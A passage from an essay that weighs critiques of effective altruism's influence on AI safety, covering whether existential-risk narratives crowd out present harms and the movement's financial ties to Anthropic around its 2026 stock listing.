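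### Does existential risk crowd out present harms?

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) accused effective altruists of driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Loi and colleagues add that longtermists can't treat present harms as equally important without giving up their method. Any small chance of saving an enormous future outweighs a violation of someone's rights today, because the method turns both into quantities.

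That is a fair objection to strong longtermism. It doesn't apply to people who worry about AI because it might kill those alive now. It also isn't evidence against the forecast dates, since someone can reject longtermist arithmetic and still expect superhuman AI in 2027.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public. In three experiments, a total of 10,800 people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm, or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in every case.

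This is good evidence against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read headlines, and it is easier for a person to worry about two problems than for a legislature to pass laws on both. Loi and colleagues are mainly concerned with money and political access. They point to a fellow whom an Open Philanthropy programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access, but not that a rule against present harms failed as a result. Much of the money might not have gone to AlgorithmWatch's causes anyway, since effective altruists who lost interest in superintelligence would be more likely to return to malaria or farm animals than to take up algorithmic discrimination.

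Loi and colleagues have a better argument about risks that are hard to model. Rights violations could weaken democracy, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. Loi and colleagues suggest that longtermists may neglect this route to disaster because it has more steps than a takeover by misaligned AI, but they accept that showing such a bias would take more research. MacAskill has moved partly towards their position. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he urges the movement to take up several of the grand challenges he described with Moorhouse, including concentrations of human power.

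### Ties to Anthropic

In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its stock market listing will send billions of dollars to the movement. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) says effective altruists are too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

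Anthropic has several ties to effective altruism and its funders. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is married to Karnofsky, who also works there. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was an early figure in effective altruism but now distances himself from it. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving the funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI. Anthropic's November 2026 listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, and Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, expects many of the newly rich employees to be effective altruists or at least sympathetic to the movement.

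Torres also brings up Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX and the purchase of a mansion near Oxford. Those may be good reasons not to trust the movement with money, but they have no bearing on how fast AI is improving.

The conflict of interest could do harm even if everyone acts in good faith. A safety group that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff may soften a report, or choose to study another company, without being asked. People who join the company can reply that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. But they then have that access to lose, so critics without it are still needed.

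Such critics exist. The day before the listing, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, criticised Anthropic's risk-taking in a statement (described in Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praises the company's willingness to take bold stands but considers its safety culture inadequate. Neither example fully answers Williams. The Center for AI Safety led the statement, and its director, Hendrycks, criticises effective altruism's influence on AI companies. Better evidence would be a funder with close ties to Anthropic paying for work that could seriously damage the company.

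These financial ties would probably distort estimates of how dangerous AI will be more than estimates of when it will become powerful. Someone who owns Anthropic shares, or hopes for a grant from someone who does, has a motive to believe both that AI will soon be enormously powerful and that Anthropic can keep it safe. The first belief is becoming easier for outsiders to test, but assessing the second still depends heavily on the judgement of people who know the company well, many of whom have a stake in it.
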